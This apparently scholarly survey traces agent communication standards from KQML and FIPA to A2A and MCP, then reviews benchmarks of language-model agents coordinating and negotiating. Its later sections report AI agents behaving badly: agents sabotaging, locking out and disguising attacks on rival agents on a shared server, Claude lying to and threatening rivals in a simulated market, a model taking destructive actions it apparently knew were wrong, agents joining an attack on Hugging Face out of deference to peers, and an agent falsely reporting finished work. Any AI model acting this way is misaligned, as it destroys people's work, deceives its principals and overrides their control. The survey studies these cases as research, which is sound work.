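The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started around 1990. The programme split the problem of sharing knowledge into three parts. The first two were tools for writing ontologies, which are shared formal vocabularies that define the terms used in messages, and a logical language for stating facts in those terms. The third was KQML, the wrapper around that content. *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997)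 describes the wrapper as expressing an attitude towards the content. For example, to get the price of IBM shares, a program sends a stock server a message labelled "ask-one", with a blank for the price. The server fills in the blank and returns it in a message labelled "tell".

No official body controlled KQML. At first its labels had only informal definitions, and communities of users could add their own. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) reported that after eight years of use, different implementations generally couldn't work together.

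The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), whose early members included British Telecom, France Telecom and Siemens, wanted to prevent this with precise definitions. Its messages look almost the same as KQML's, but FIPA defined each of its 22 message types in formal logic. It approved its first specifications in October 1997 (FIPA, 1997), and its language became a final standard in December 2002.

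### A call for proposals, field by field

The FIPA (2002) library of message types includes an example of an agent that wants to buy 50 boxes of plums. The table shows the agent's message, with the two agents renamed "buyer" and "seller".

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| performative | `cfp` | The sender is calling for proposals. |
| sender | buyer | This agent wants the plums. |
| receiver | seller | This agent should reply. The field can also list several agents. |
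| content (action) | `(sell plum 50)` | The seller would sell 50 boxes of plums. |
| content (condition) | `(any ?x (and (= (price plum) ?x) (< ?x 10)))` | The seller should name any price *x* below 10. |
| ontology | `fruit-market` | This vocabulary defines "plum", "price" and "sell". |
| language | `fipa-sl` | The content is in FIPA's own logical language. |

The companion standard on message structure, also from FIPA (2002), lists seven more fields. One names the protocol the agents are following, such as the Contract Net. Another distinguishes simultaneous conversations, and a third says when the sender wants an answer by. The performative is the only required field. FIPA warned developers that using the language without a protocol would be "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

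The seller can answer with a "propose" message that offers the plums for $5, and the buyer can then accept or reject the proposal. Officially, all these messages are about what the agents believe and intend. The simplest is "inform". Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement *p* only if

Bᵢ p ∧ ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ p ∨ Uifⱼ p)

Here Bᵢ p means that *i* believes *p*. Bifⱼ p means that *j* believes either *p* or not *p*, and Uifⱼ p means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. The sender must therefore believe what it says, and it must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it.

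FIPA defines a proposal as an "inform" about the sender's future intentions. The seller tells the buyer that it will intend to sell the plums for $5 once the buyer intends it to. In a call for proposals, the buyer asks about the same intentions, specifically what price the seller would be willing to sell at if the buyer wanted it to. The buyer may ask only if it has no answer yet and doesn't believe the seller already intends to give one.

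Under these definitions, a seller that doesn't intend to deliver breaks the standard as soon as it makes the offer, but its message looks exactly like an honest one. FIPA treated insincere agents as outside the scope of its specification and acknowledged that testing whether an agent conforms to the formal model was an unsolved problem.

### What an outsider can check

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued in 1998 that a standard is useless if nobody can test whether agents comply with it. When a deal breaks down, someone must be able to determine which agent was at fault. Suppose an agent announces that it is raining. To check that it followed the rules, an inspector would have to find out whether it believed this, and most programs don't store their beliefs anywhere. Even if two programs contain identical lists labelled "beliefs", the rest of their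 code may make them act differently, so the lists don't show what either program believes. In practice, an agent would be counted as compliant whenever its designer's documentation said it was.

The definitions were a poor fit for bargaining even when agents were honest. An agent might want to close a deal formally by saying "Okay, so the price is $5", but it couldn't use an "inform" to do so because it would believe that the other agent already knew the price. Huhns and Singh added that an engineer's agent couldn't discuss a possible design, because it was allowed to assert only what it was certain of.

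Singh proposed defining messages by their public consequences instead. Someone who bids at Sotheby's owes the price even if they never meant to pay. In the same way, an agent's offer should create a commitment, whatever the agent privately intends. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, define a commitment by four things: a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and a result that the debtor must bring about if the condition is met. The plum seller's offer would create this one:

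C(seller, buyer, buyer pays $5, seller delivers 50 boxes)

Anyone who can see the messages, payments and deliveries can then track the commitment. For example, the offer might be open until noon and promise delivery by Friday.

| Event | What an observer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The seller makes the offer. | The seller must deliver by Friday if the buyer pays by noon. |
| The buyer pays at 11:00. | The seller now owes the plums unconditionally. |
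| The plums arrive on Thursday. | The seller has met its commitment. |
| No plums arrive by Friday. | The seller has broken its commitment. |

In Singh's approach, a protocol is a set of commitments that come with a role. An agent that joins a market as a seller might have to answer requests for prices, quote everyone the same price within a given period, and honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. The equal-price rule prevents some of the dishonesty that FIPA's sincerity condition was meant to prevent, but a third party can check it by comparing messages, so companies can keep their agents' code secret.

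In about 2001, FIPA invited proposals for a language that didn't depend on mental states. Andrew Jones, who responded, recalls some enthusiasm, but FIPA didn't follow up and kept its original approach. By 2011, Chopra and eight colleagues, who disagreed about much else, had agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems and that commitments were an important alternative.

They still disagreed about how much commitments could achieve. Frank Dignum, a member of the group, objected that recording a commitment doesn't determine how an agent will behave, so some institution has to respond when agents break their word. Amit Chopra replied that commitments are for judging whether an agent has complied, and that what happens next is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the definition, but a buyer who has paid for plums and not received them needs to know both whether the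 seller broke a commitment and what happens if so.

Records of commitments can also conflict, because messages take time to arrive. If the seller withdraws its offer while the buyer's acceptance is on its way, the buyer may conclude that they have a deal while the seller concludes that they don't. Chopra and Singh worked out rules for updating commitments that avoid such mismatches.

### The practical problems

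Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin, who had helped develop KQML, thought the debate about meaning had drawn attention away from more urgent problems. They wrote in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that semantics is the least important concern for someone building an agent system. A developer needs software to write and read messages, services that let agents register and find each other, and code that acts on each type of message. Developers should only have to write the last of these anew for each project. But there was no service where a new agent could register simply by sending a message, so every team built its own. A KQML message might come from an agent called "joe", but the name didn't include joe's network address.

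The formal definitions of messages such as "tell" were hard to use because they relied on logics that computers often couldn't process efficiently, or at all. Programmers therefore tended to follow their own intuitions about what the messages meant. In the spring of 1998, Labrou and colleagues found no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA's language.

Labrou and Finin saw more promise in conversation protocols, which specify the order of messages for a task such as an auction. These protocols meet only part of Singh's demand. An observer can check whether an agent sends its messages in the right order, but a seller can follow every step and still not deliver.

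These practical problems explain the early stall better than Singh's objection does, because agents must find each other before they can make or break a promise. A good directory would have brought strangers together, but they would still have needed a way to hold each other to their deals.

### Other explanations

Shared vocabularies took a lot of work to maintain. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 protocols, lists the work of maintaining ontologies among the reasons that earlier standards had trouble spreading. Even traders in a fruit market have to agree on whether a price is for one box or the whole order, how big a box is and whether delivery is included. They then all have to adopt the same definitions and update them together. An agent that receives a message in an unfamiliar vocabulary can only reply "not-understood", and FIPA's example of that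 reply involves an ontology the receiver doesn't recognise.

The earlier successes support this explanation, because a factory's owner can impose one vocabulary on every machine. But if vocabulary had been the main obstacle, open negotiation should at least have taken hold in markets for standard commodities, where traders need only a few terms.

The difficulty of expressing preferences as numbers also only partly explains the stall. It can explain why people didn't let agents book their trips, but not why they didn't let agents haggle over plums, where a buyer could just set a maximum price. And suppliers in CombineNet's auctions did put prices on complicated packages when enough money was at stake.

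Strangers also need to know whom they are dealing with and where to turn if a deal goes wrong. Huhns and Singh pointed out that KQML could not authenticate agents or guarantee that nobody had altered a message. Labrou and Finin replied that the web already had certificates and encryption for this. They were probably right about identity, but a certificate shows only who controls a server, not whether an agent had authority to agree to a price, and it won't get a cheated buyer's money back. The auctions that did work between rivals had an operator who could make the results binding, which suggests that the lack of recourse was a real barrier. The evidence is indirect, though, because agents that never traded with strangers had no disputes to settle.

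Agent languages also had to compete with the web. KQML was older than the web, and both languages used a format derived from Lisp, a programming language popular in artificial-intelligence research. Labrou and colleagues observed in 1999 that no major company had shown an interest in agent languages and no internet standards body had them on its agenda. Businesses could exchange data in ordinary web formats, which had plenty of tools. Labrou and Finin recommended putting agent messages into XML, one of these formats. OWL-S, a system for describing web services in formal vocabularies, had a web-friendly format, but according to Yuan and colleagues it saw little adoption because it was brittle and took too much engineering work.

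Labrou and colleagues blamed KQML's incompatible versions mainly on "a lack of a real motivation" to make them compatible. Research groups gained nothing by connecting their agents to anyone else's. Weak demand is hard to separate from the other causes, because few companies would want a market with no way to identify traders or enforce deals. But companies paid for agents in factories and haulage during the same period, so they were willing to invest where they saw a benefit.

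On this evidence, open negotiation stalled in its first decade mainly because demand was weak and infrastructure was missing. The difficulty of agreeing on a shared vocabulary also held it back, especially for complicated goods. Problems with verification and recourse mattered less at the time, but only because so few agents got as far as trading with strangers.

### A2A and MCP

Two newer standards provide much of the infrastructure that Labrou and Finin found missing. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect language-model agents to tools and data. A program such as a calendar or database describes the operations it offers, and the agent calls them with structured messages. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other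 agents read the card and send tasks to the agent that published it.

A2A has spread quickly. When the Linux Foundation (2025) took over the project that June, its stated aim was secure communication and collaboration between agents across different systems. The Agentic AI Foundation, which A2A has since joined, reports that a rival protocol from IBM merged into A2A in August 2025 and that the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. That version added digitally signed agent cards. In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations and active use in several industries. Microsoft (2026) lets developers combine remote A2A agents with their own in a single workflow, or offer their own agents to outside partners. Bădică and colleagues (2025) noted that MCP has become a common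 way to give agents access to tools.

These figures come from the project's backers. They measure support for exchanging tasks and don't show that agents from different companies bargain with each other. The "version negotiation" in version 1.0 only lets two agents agree on which version of A2A to use.

| | FIPA's language | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it connects | Agents with agents | Agents with agents | Agents with tools and data |
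| How agents find out what is on offer | Directory services | Agent cards | Lists of operations |
| What messages contain | Formal logic, with an ontology | Text, files or structured data | Structured calls and results |
| Standard messages for bargaining | Call for proposals, propose, accept, reject | None | None |
| What an offer officially means | The sender's intentions | Not defined | Not defined |
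| Record of who owes what | None | None | None |

Suppose a shop's agent uses A2A to ask a wholesaler's agent for 50 boxes of plums, and the reply is "We can do $5." A2A delivers both messages and tracks the task, but it doesn't define whether the reply is a firm offer, how long it lasts, or what the wholesaler owes if it takes the money and sends nothing. Singh, in Chopra and colleagues' paper, notes that a price quote in a typical shop is a firm offer, while on a stock market it may only report the last trade.

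A2A doesn't cover the wholesaler's conduct either. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the protocol doesn't describe what a vendor's agent does inside its own process. Companies can agree on extra rules to run on top of A2A, and can add software that checks negotiation messages, but they have to write those rules themselves. Similarly, MCP specifies how an agent can call a tool that changes a shared database, but not what the agent owes to others who rely on the same data.

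### What language models change

Language models remove much of the vocabulary problem. An agent that uses one can read "fifty crates of plums, under a tenner" without a fruit-market ontology, and it can usually match two companies' product lists even if they use different terms. Traders therefore don't all have to adopt the same definitions before they can start dealing.

The case against relying on this is that formal languages existed partly to avoid the ambiguity of ordinary speech. In Huhns and Singh's example, "It's cold here" could be a remark about the temperature or a request to turn up the heat. A FIPA label would show which was meant. Yuan and colleagues note that a human travel agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" would ask which Springfield. They found that current protocols do little to help agents ask such questions or confirm that they mean the same thing. An A2A agent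 can pause a task to ask for more information, but it must first notice that something is unclear.

Misunderstandings may also be harder to detect. A FIPA agent that didn't recognise a vocabulary could reply "not-understood", and the sender would know that nothing had happened. A language-model agent is more likely to act on a plausible reading, so a mistake in a flight booking, for example, may go unnoticed until the passenger lands in the wrong state. When agents bargain, the best compromise is probably to discuss terms in ordinary language and then put the price, quantity, deadline and acceptance into fields with fixed meanings. This needs a much smaller shared vocabulary than FIPA's designers had in mind.

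Preferences are easier to handle too, since a language model can infer many of them from a principal's instructions. But an agent may correctly infer that a shop would accept slightly bruised plums at a lower price and still have no authority to buy them. MCP can give the agent access to the shop's ordering system, and A2A can put it in touch with a wholesaler, but neither lets the wholesaler check what the shop has authorised its agent to agree to. Signed agent cards help to confirm which organisation published a card, which is an advance on KQML, but they don't prove that the organisation has authorised every concession its agent makes.

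Verification remains difficult, and the problem with mental states is at least as serious as it was in 1998. Bădică and colleagues describe a language model's knowledge as implicit in billions of numerical weights, with no list of beliefs to inspect. They add that telling a model a new fact doesn't permanently change its knowledge, because the fact lasts only while it stays in the text the model is working from or in a separate memory. An agent that agrees on Monday to leave a file alone may have no trace of the promise on Tuesday unless some other program has stored it. Public commitments therefore suit language-model agents even better than the agents Singh was writing about, because the public record lasts even if the agent doesn't retain the promise.

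A language model can help check that record by flagging broken promises in thousands of messages. But it can't determine from the messages alone whether the plums were ripe or the software worked, so someone still has to inspect what the seller delivered.

Recourse has changed least. If the wholesaler's agent takes $5 and sends nothing, a complete record of the commitment shows who is at fault. But someone still has to be able to make the wholesaler pay, as with the penalty clauses in earlier contracts.

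## How do language-model agents come into destructive conflict?

Agents that share a codebase or a server can damage each other's work before they have made any agreement. This happens even when their principals have compatible goals.

### Compatible tasks that collide

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features often affected the same code, but the researchers had written versions of the program that included all of them and passed every test. Both principals could therefore have had what they wanted, so any conflict was interference.

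Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and could message the other at any time. When both had finished, the researchers merged the copies, used a small model to fix trivial clashes such as differences in formatting, and ran the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

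The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced clashes when the copies were merged, especially if an agent sent a plan at the start, but they didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed task, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, and the program didn't work even though the copies merged cleanly.

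Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its plan and the other carried on as if the planned code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported adding it, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't have discovered this before the merge because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication breakdowns, such as an agent never answering a direct question.

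Newer systems score much higher. *Relic* (2026) presents a method of organising agents and reports that its pairs completed 79.1% of the benchmark's usable tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier system of two equal partners. But splitting the work can still lower the score. On 47 of the tasks, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26, an ordinary pair using the same model completed 13, and a pair organised by Relic's method completed 28. So the model could do the work, and the ordinary pair's problem was coordination.

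### Agents that don't know about each other

CooperBench's agents knew that they had a partner, but in a large company, two developers may each give an agent a task without knowing about the other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of tasks to study this situation in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and neither version includes both features.

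Mediratta and colleagues call pairs like this "contradictory", but they made sure each one had a solution that satisfied both developers, so these are also cases of interference. In their other pairs, the agents write separate pieces of code that have to fit together, and may fail because one piece supplies data in a format that the other isn't written to handle.

The table shows how often both requests worked in the final program when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

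| | Agents change the same code | Agents write code that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, each told that another exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with the most successful message system | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents with each other's requests and orders to solve both | 56% | 83% |

Three other models, each tested with two coding tools, showed the same pattern. On average, their success rate fell from 60% to 19% when the agents had to change the same code, and from 72% to 53% when their code had to fit together.

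Most of the agents were competent at their own jobs. In 58% of the failures where two Opus agents changed the same code, each agent's work passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed both sets of tests. Learning only that another agent existed made no significant difference. Having the other agent's actual request helped most, though the agents in that test were also told to work on both problems together.

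The agents usually discussed the right things. When they had to change the same code, they reached a concrete agreement in 59% of their conversations, for example on what to call something or who would edit it. But they tended to check for messages only when they started and finished work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read less than a quarter before making their first edit. By the time an agent read a message, it might already have built something incompatible. Late reading can't be the whole explanation, because CooperBench delivered messages automatically and its agents still failed. Some of Mediratta's pairs also agreed on a sound design and then failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

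All these agents worked on separate copies, so they couldn't damage each other's work until the end. Mediratta and colleagues also had agents work one after the other on a single copy, which raised the success rate. But when both agents had to change the same code, the second overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handovers. Across all runs with handovers, the first developer's request worked 37% of the time after an overwrite, compared with 73% otherwise.

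Giving the second agent a history of the edits raised overwriting from 15% of handovers to 30%. Without the history, the agent sometimes treated the new code as part of the original program and built on it. With the history, it often compared the other agent's edits with its own instructions, took them for failed attempts at its own task, and replaced them. This conflict is destructive even though neither agent is hostile, because a developer loses finished work that somebody else's agent mistook for an error.

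Both benchmarks consist of tasks chosen to collide, so their results don't show how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary use.

### The same choice at the same time

Agents can also get in each other's way because they are too similar. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

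An example shows why an agent might do this. Suppose ten agents want to use a server that accepts one job a minute, chosen at random from the requests it receives. If every agent asks once a minute, each has a one-in-ten chance of getting the slot. An agent that asks 30 times a second will get nearly every slot as long as the others don't copy it. If all ten do the same, each is back to a one-in-ten chance, and the server has to handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of ten.

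This can happen even if no agent is hostile. The queue is mainly a case of interference, because a schedule would get the same jobs through without the flood of requests. There is also a small conflict of interest, since each agent wants its own jobs to go first, so an agreement to ask less often would be unstable unless the system limited requests.

Anthropic attributes floods like this partly to how similar agents are. Agents differ only in the model they use, the software around it and the information they have been working with. When all three are the same or similar, agents tend to make the same choice even if thousands are available. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game together gave their separate lines of work the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program,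 and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. So if one agent has a bad idea, such as flooding a queue, other copies of the same model are likely to have it too.

Similarity between agents also caused trouble in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests clearly conflict. Each player gains by betraying the others, but they all do better if nobody betrays than if everybody does. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, yet they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply cut their total reward.

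Using the same model doesn't reliably help agents make matching choices. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, 53% of the failures on code that had to fit together came from two agents with the same model choosing different names, inputs or data formats. The agents had different tasks, and so different information. Copies of a model are therefore most likely to conflict when they face the same situation and need to act differently.

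Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that there is still reason for concern, because many agents may share one environment, such as a company's codebase, and something in it could make them all misbehave at once.

Training can also create conflict. Anderson describes an example from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic introduced training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed this training and other training specific to business. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Competing sellers have a real conflict of interest, but these agents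 made it more destructive than necessary.

### Three agents and one server

The most severe conflicts came from incompatible instructions. In the experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of the same Claude model had access to one server, which ran a software backend written in Python. Anthropic told one agent to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model and watched each run for four hours.

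All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others', using more aggressive methods as the conflict went on. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised some of the sabotage.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out of the server.
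- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when the four hours ended.

*When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% of runs with Opus 4.6, the older models, ended by force. Dozens more runs with these two models never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

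### Why the agents fought

The first part of Anthropic's explanation is that the agents interpreted interference as hostility. The Rust agent saw that somebody kept replacing its work, and it didn't consider that the other agents might have different orders. Anthropic thinks the two older models behaved worst because they repeatedly failed to take the other agents' goals into account.

The agents also kept pursuing the literal instruction. Someone who asks an agent to buy new shoes also cares about the size and the price, even if they mention neither. Similarly, someone who asks for a backend in Rust presumably doesn't want the agent to lock a colleague out of the server to get it. An agent that considers only the stated goal will treat each obstacle as something to overcome.

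The more successful runs support this account. In many of them, the agents recognised that they had conflicting orders, then apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in. Mediratta and colleagues' results also support it, since their agents gained much more from having each other's requests than from learning that another agent existed.

Misunderstanding can't explain every conflict, because an agent can understand that its opponents are legitimate and still consider force if it expects the conflict to continue. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still considered it because the alternative might be an endless fight that left the server unusable.

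More capable models were not reliably more conciliatory. Agents based on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic's chart counts these runs as truces, so the 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 includes runs in which the agents fought first. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner.

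Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 found a similar tendency in agents working alone. The model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some cases, measurements of its internal activity indicated that it was aware it was doing something wrong. Mythos 5 still ended the migration conflict far better than the two older models, but the models differ in both training and capability, so the experiment can't show which explains the result.

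The setting was also unusually dangerous. The researchers deliberately assigned conflicting tasks and gave the agents full control of the server, which *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) compares to a stress test. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details of the case. The results therefore show how such a conflict can develop and end, but not how common it is. Anderson expects that as training makes agents more eager to complete their tasks, smaller mistakes may be enough to start a conflict.

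### Who can concede?

Better communication would have resolved most of the collisions in the coding benchmarks, because a single program could have satisfied both principals. In the migration conflict, three principals each want the backend moved from Python to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), so any choice satisfies at most one of them, and staying in Python satisfies none.

The agents could still bargain over who wins. Suppose each principal values a backend in the language they requested at $900 and any other backend at nothing. A fight that nobody wins costs each principal $100 in wasted computing and repairs. If the three agents draw lots, each principal gains $300 on average instead of losing $100, so under bargaining theory all three agents should accept the draw.

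But none of the principals has agreed to gamble, so the two agents that lose the draw will have given up something that belonged to their principals. The draw also works only if no agent can win by force. If the Rust agent is sure it can shut the others out at a cost of $100, fighting is worth $800 to its principal, and the agent has no reason to accept a one-in-three chance of $900.

A truce may therefore be a failure from a principal's point of view. In some Mythos 5 runs, the agents chose a winner through a performance contest, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce* objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for without having any say. Two of them had to lose in any case, but that doesn't settle who should choose the losers. A user might accept losing because the project's owner decided against them, but still object to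 losing because their own agent agreed to a contest.

In other truces, the agents stop and ask for a human, so no agent has to give up its principal's goal. The humans may turn out to want only a faster backend, whatever its language. If they do disagree, someone with authority over the server can decide. Anthropic's figure of 98% combines both kinds of truce, so it doesn't show how often the agents left the decision to the people entitled to make it.

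An agent that stops alone leaves the server to whichever agent keeps going, which is how a conflict ends in passivity. All three have to stop and wait until somebody answers. People also use agents to avoid supervising every step, so an agent that asks about every obstacle isn't much use. Anthropic describes this as an unresolved tension between letting agents work alone and having them defer to humans.

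Training agents to give way to each other more readily may prevent a fight over a server, but it could also lead them to join a group in doing something harmful. Anderson describes a group of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. One of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so, and OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents contributed to this deference.

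Principals can avoid part of the difficulty by authorizing agents in advance to yield under specific conditions. An instruction to "use Go unless the project's owner has chosen another language" would let the Go agent yield as soon as it saw the owner's decision, but not because the Rust agent had proposed a contest. This helps only if the owner has made a decision and the agent can tell that it is genuine.

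## Can language-model agents carry out the classical protocols?

The theorems about classical protocols assume that agents follow the rules and choose well among the available moves. Training on text doesn't guarantee that a language model will do either, so the agents fighting over a server may not be able to settle by bargaining.

An agent's performance under a protocol has three separate parts: whether its messages are valid (allowed by the rules), whether it reaches good deals, and whether it plays honestly, for example by bidding what something is worth to it. An agent can do some of these without the others. In the telephone auction, MCI could carry a call for 18 cents a minute and AT&T for 20. If MCI's agent had bid 19, its message would have been valid and the call would still have gone to the cheapest carrier, but the bid would not have been honest.

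### Valid messages

In 2024, many models had trouble just keeping to a message format. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) had models haggle over the prices of 930 products from Amazon. At each turn, a model had to write a message and choose an action, such as making an offer or accepting one. When OpenAI's ChatGPT played both buyer and seller, 94% of sessions ended in the required format. When the buyer was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, only 54% did.

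Newer models rarely break the rules of a negotiation. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 models each played 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated opponent. Every agent had a private limit, the most it could pay as a buyer or the least it could accept as a seller. An agent committed a critical violation if it went beyond its own limit, named a price outside the permitted range or made an invalid move. Seven of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, committed none. The worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, committed violations in 2.06% of its negotiations, or about 37. This count excludes lesser breaches, such as a buyer lowering an offer it had already made.

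If a company used the worst of these models to run 10,000 negotiations a day, about 200 would have a critical violation. A program that checks messages can stop many of these violations before they do harm.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, designed a checker of this kind for agents that communicate over A2A. They first wrote two classical protocols, alternating offers and a sealed-bid auction, as formats for A2A messages. In the bargaining protocol, for example, an offer must contain the turn number, the deadline and the share of each good that the sender wants to keep. The checker then handles each message as follows:

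1. It confirms that the message has all the required fields and obeys the protocol's rules. For example, the turn number must be one higher than the last, and the deadline must not have changed.
2. If the message breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the sender with an error, and the other agent never receives it.
3. If the message is valid but looks like a mistake, the checker adds a note and delivers it.
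4. It records the message and the result of the check.

In the auction, only the auctioneer may receive a bid before bidding closes. Each bid also carries a code that the bidder computes from the bid and a secret number. The bidder later reveals both, and if they don't match the code, the bidder must have changed its bid.

The checker does much the same job as AMELI's governors and has the same weakness, which is that it depends on how well its rules are worded. One rule flags an offer as a possible mistake if it is worse for the sender than the sender's last offer, which is true of every ordinary concession. Another caps the two agents' combined claims in their latest offers at 100% of each good. Taken literally, this would prevent an agent offered 30% of a good from asking for half.

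There is less evidence about the Contract Net. Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026), in *LLM-X*, built a message system in which one agent, the manager, calls for proposals and 5, 9 or 12 contractors reply with offers. They describe their tests as evaluating negotiation based on language models, but every agent was a scripted Python program and no live language model took part. With 12 contractors, the system carried 9,672 offers in 12 hours, and a round took about 6 milliseconds on average. In the short runs where the manager waited for every offer, it never accepted one, so those runs ended before a contract was awarded. The tests show that the system can deliver messages reliably, but they provide no evidence that a language model would announce a task clearly, bid sensibly or choose the right contractor.

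### Dividing two goods

Albayaydh and Zhao tested their bargaining protocol with live models. Two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, each unit of A was worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and the values were reversed for B. Neither agent could see the other's values.

| Division | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
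| Each takes half of both goods | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Each takes 60 units of its preferred good and 40 of the other | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Each takes all of its preferred good | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Both agents do better by trading than by splitting everything evenly. Albayaydh and Zhao chose these values to test whether agents would look for the trade or settle for the even split, which looks fair. They measured a deal's efficiency as its total value divided by the best possible total, so an even split scores 75%.

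The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents talked without message rules. In the second, they had to use the rules, but nothing checked their messages. In the third, the checker was on. The agents ran on either Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout, two small Meta models that are far behind the leading models of 2026. Each model bargained only with a copy of itself, in 30 trials per condition.

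| | Free conversation | Message rules | Message rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | |
| Trials that ended in a deal | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average efficiency of deals | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Spread of efficiency (standard deviation, in points) | 10.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | | | |
| Trials that ended in a deal | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Average efficiency of deals | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
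| Spread of efficiency (standard deviation, in points) | 9.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The message rules raised agreement to 100% without the checker. But the improvement was smaller than it looks, because some free conversations were wrongly counted as failures. A program decided whether the agents had agreed by searching their messages for set phrases, and an early version put the smaller model's success rate at only 70%. Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the program, reran the trials and got 90%, then read the three remaining failed conversations in full.

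In one of the three trials scored as failures, an agent called 60 units of A and 40 of B "the agreed-upon allocation" but did not use the word ACCEPT. In another, the agent wrote ACCEPT, but not on a separate line as the program required. Only the third was a real failure, because an agent accepted its own counter-proposal. The true success rate was therefore 29 trials out of 30, or about 97%. Albayaydh and Zhao did not audit the 93.3% success rate for Llama 4 Scout, which may also be too low.

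So these agents could nearly always reach a deal by talking, and the message rules mainly let a program tell when they had. This is still useful, because a marketplace has to recognise an acceptance before it can charge anyone.

The rules had less effect on the quality of the deals. The smaller model's deals were about as good as an even split in all three conditions. Llama 4 Scout improved more, but its deals still got only about a third of the way from an even split to the best trade. These comparisons are approximate because the values of the goods varied between trials. Adding the checker raised average efficiency by 2.4 points for one model and lowered it by 0.7 points for the other.

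Unsurprisingly, the checker made little difference here, since an even split breaks no rule and finding a better offer depends on strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them concede too early and favour splits that sound fair, though they didn't test this.

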